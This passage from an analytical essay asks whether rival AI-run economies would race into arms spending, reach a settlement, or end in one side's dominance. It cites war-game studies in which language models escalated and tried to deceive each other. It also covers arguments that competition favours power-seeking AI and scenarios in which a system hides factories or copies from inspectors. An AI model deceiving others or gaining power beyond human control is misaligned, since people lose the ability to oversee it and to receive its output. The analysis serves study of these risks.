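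GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on its opponent and whether the game had a deadline. Against a copy of itself, it played for 40 turns without a spiral. Against the other models, it lost every open-ended game but won three-quarters of the games with a deadline, in which it escalated much more readily. Payne's simulation also occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one to represent accidents. This happened in 86 per cent of the games, so some of the escalation came from the simulation's rules.

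In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a simpler game to isolate causes. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a rival that did nothing. The study ran 320 games across four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the games with two agents and no known end. That share rose to 81.3 per cent with three agents and to 100 per cent when two agents knew the game would last ten periods, but fell to 42.5 per cent when two agents could send each other messages.

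These differences are consistent with theories in which a third rival or a fixed end date makes peace harder to keep. But in games between two agents with no known end date, nearly all the wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other act. The game gives agents no build-up to observe and no time to respond to one, so it leaves out what might keep well-informed rivals at peace.

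The results may also depend heavily on chance and wording. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and asked every question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times only 43 per cent of the time. Language models are also not necessarily good strategists. In *Not Yet* (2026), humans beat them in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several battlefields. No model in any of these experiments divided an economy's output among arms, investment and consumption, so the experiments do not measure a burden.

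### The case for a spiral

A spiral could happen even if no system aimed for war, because when economies grow fast, diverting even a small share of output leaves a system far behind a rival that reinvests everything. Suppose two equally large AI economies could each double every month by reinvesting all their output, but one gave a tenth of its output to people. The other would be about five times as large after two years and 64 times as large after five. If full reinvestment doubled output only every three years, the gap after five years would be 12 per cent.

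The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that whatever most space colonists want, the ones at the frontier will be those whose behaviour spreads fastest. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that are good at gaining power. Binder likewise argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to keep choosing slow growth.

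The closest precedent is the competition among trees and roots, which have no foresight. At first the systems would spend nearly everything on expansion, because there would still be unused land, ore and sunlight. Once rivals had claimed all of these, investment would bring little growth, and a system could gain only at another's expense. The value of growth would then no longer restrain arms spending, which could approach the very high shares in the contest model where everything is at stake. If arms and expansion took 95 per cent of output, people could receive at most the other 5 per cent. Once output had grown twentyfold, that 5 per cent would equal everything the world produces today, but people would receive it only if somebody could make the systems hand it over.

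However, selection requires more than a difference in growth. It works best when there are many rivals and the slower ones lose what they have. If defence were strong enough, a system one sixty-fourth the size of its rival could survive indefinitely and keep giving a tenth of its output to people. If there were only two or three systems, they might also foresee the result and agree to avoid it.

### The case for a settlement

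In that contest, two equal rivals each end up with a quarter of what they could jointly produce, because half of it goes to arms. If they agreed to divide everything equally instead of arming, each would have twice as much. States often fail to reach such agreements because neither side can prove that it will keep its word.

Rival AI systems might be able to prove their intentions by letting each other inspect their code and test copies of themselves. They could also build a successor together that pursued both sets of aims, and hand their factories over to it. The nearest historical precedent for such a merger is the union of the American states.

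Current models offer only weak evidence for this. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated with a stranger as much as with a copy of themselves if the stranger's choices were correlated with their own. Different systems might therefore cooperate if they could show that they decide in similar ways. But in *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, models cooperated only 44 per cent of the time in dilemmas such as a race to build autonomous weapons, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. Payne's models also tried to deceive each other about their intentions.

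Deception is the main obstacle to a settlement. A system could open its code to inspection and still hide a factory or a copy of itself with different aims. Inspectors would have to rule this out while both economies were doubling every month. Slower growth would make a settlement much easier, since rivals that doubled once a year would have seven months instead of 18 days to discover a violation.

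### The case for an early end

A long race requires rivals that stay roughly equal, and fast growth makes that unlikely. If two equal rivals each double in size every month but one starts three months later, the leader stays eight times as large. They would have to start within 18 days of each other to keep the lead below 1.5 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power.

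Davidson and MacAskill ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a country began with a quarter of world output and the others did not grow, it would match their combined output after 48 days if its output doubled every month, or after 19 months if it doubled every year. The outcome would resemble Qin's conquest of the other Chinese states, which left it with no equal to arm against. With monthly doubling, any heavy burden of arming might therefore last only weeks.

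The case is weaker if growth speeds up gradually, as it probably would while robots depended on existing factories. Rivals would then have years to notice and copy the methods. Nuclear weapons could also protect a country with a much smaller economy, as long as the weapons could still reach their targets.

But a rival that expected to lose this protection might attack before that happened. Moltke reasoned this way about Russia in 1914, when he thought Germany had two or three years left. With monthly doubling, that time could shrink to weeks. Like the race before 1914, a race between AI systems could end in war long before arms took up much of either side's output.
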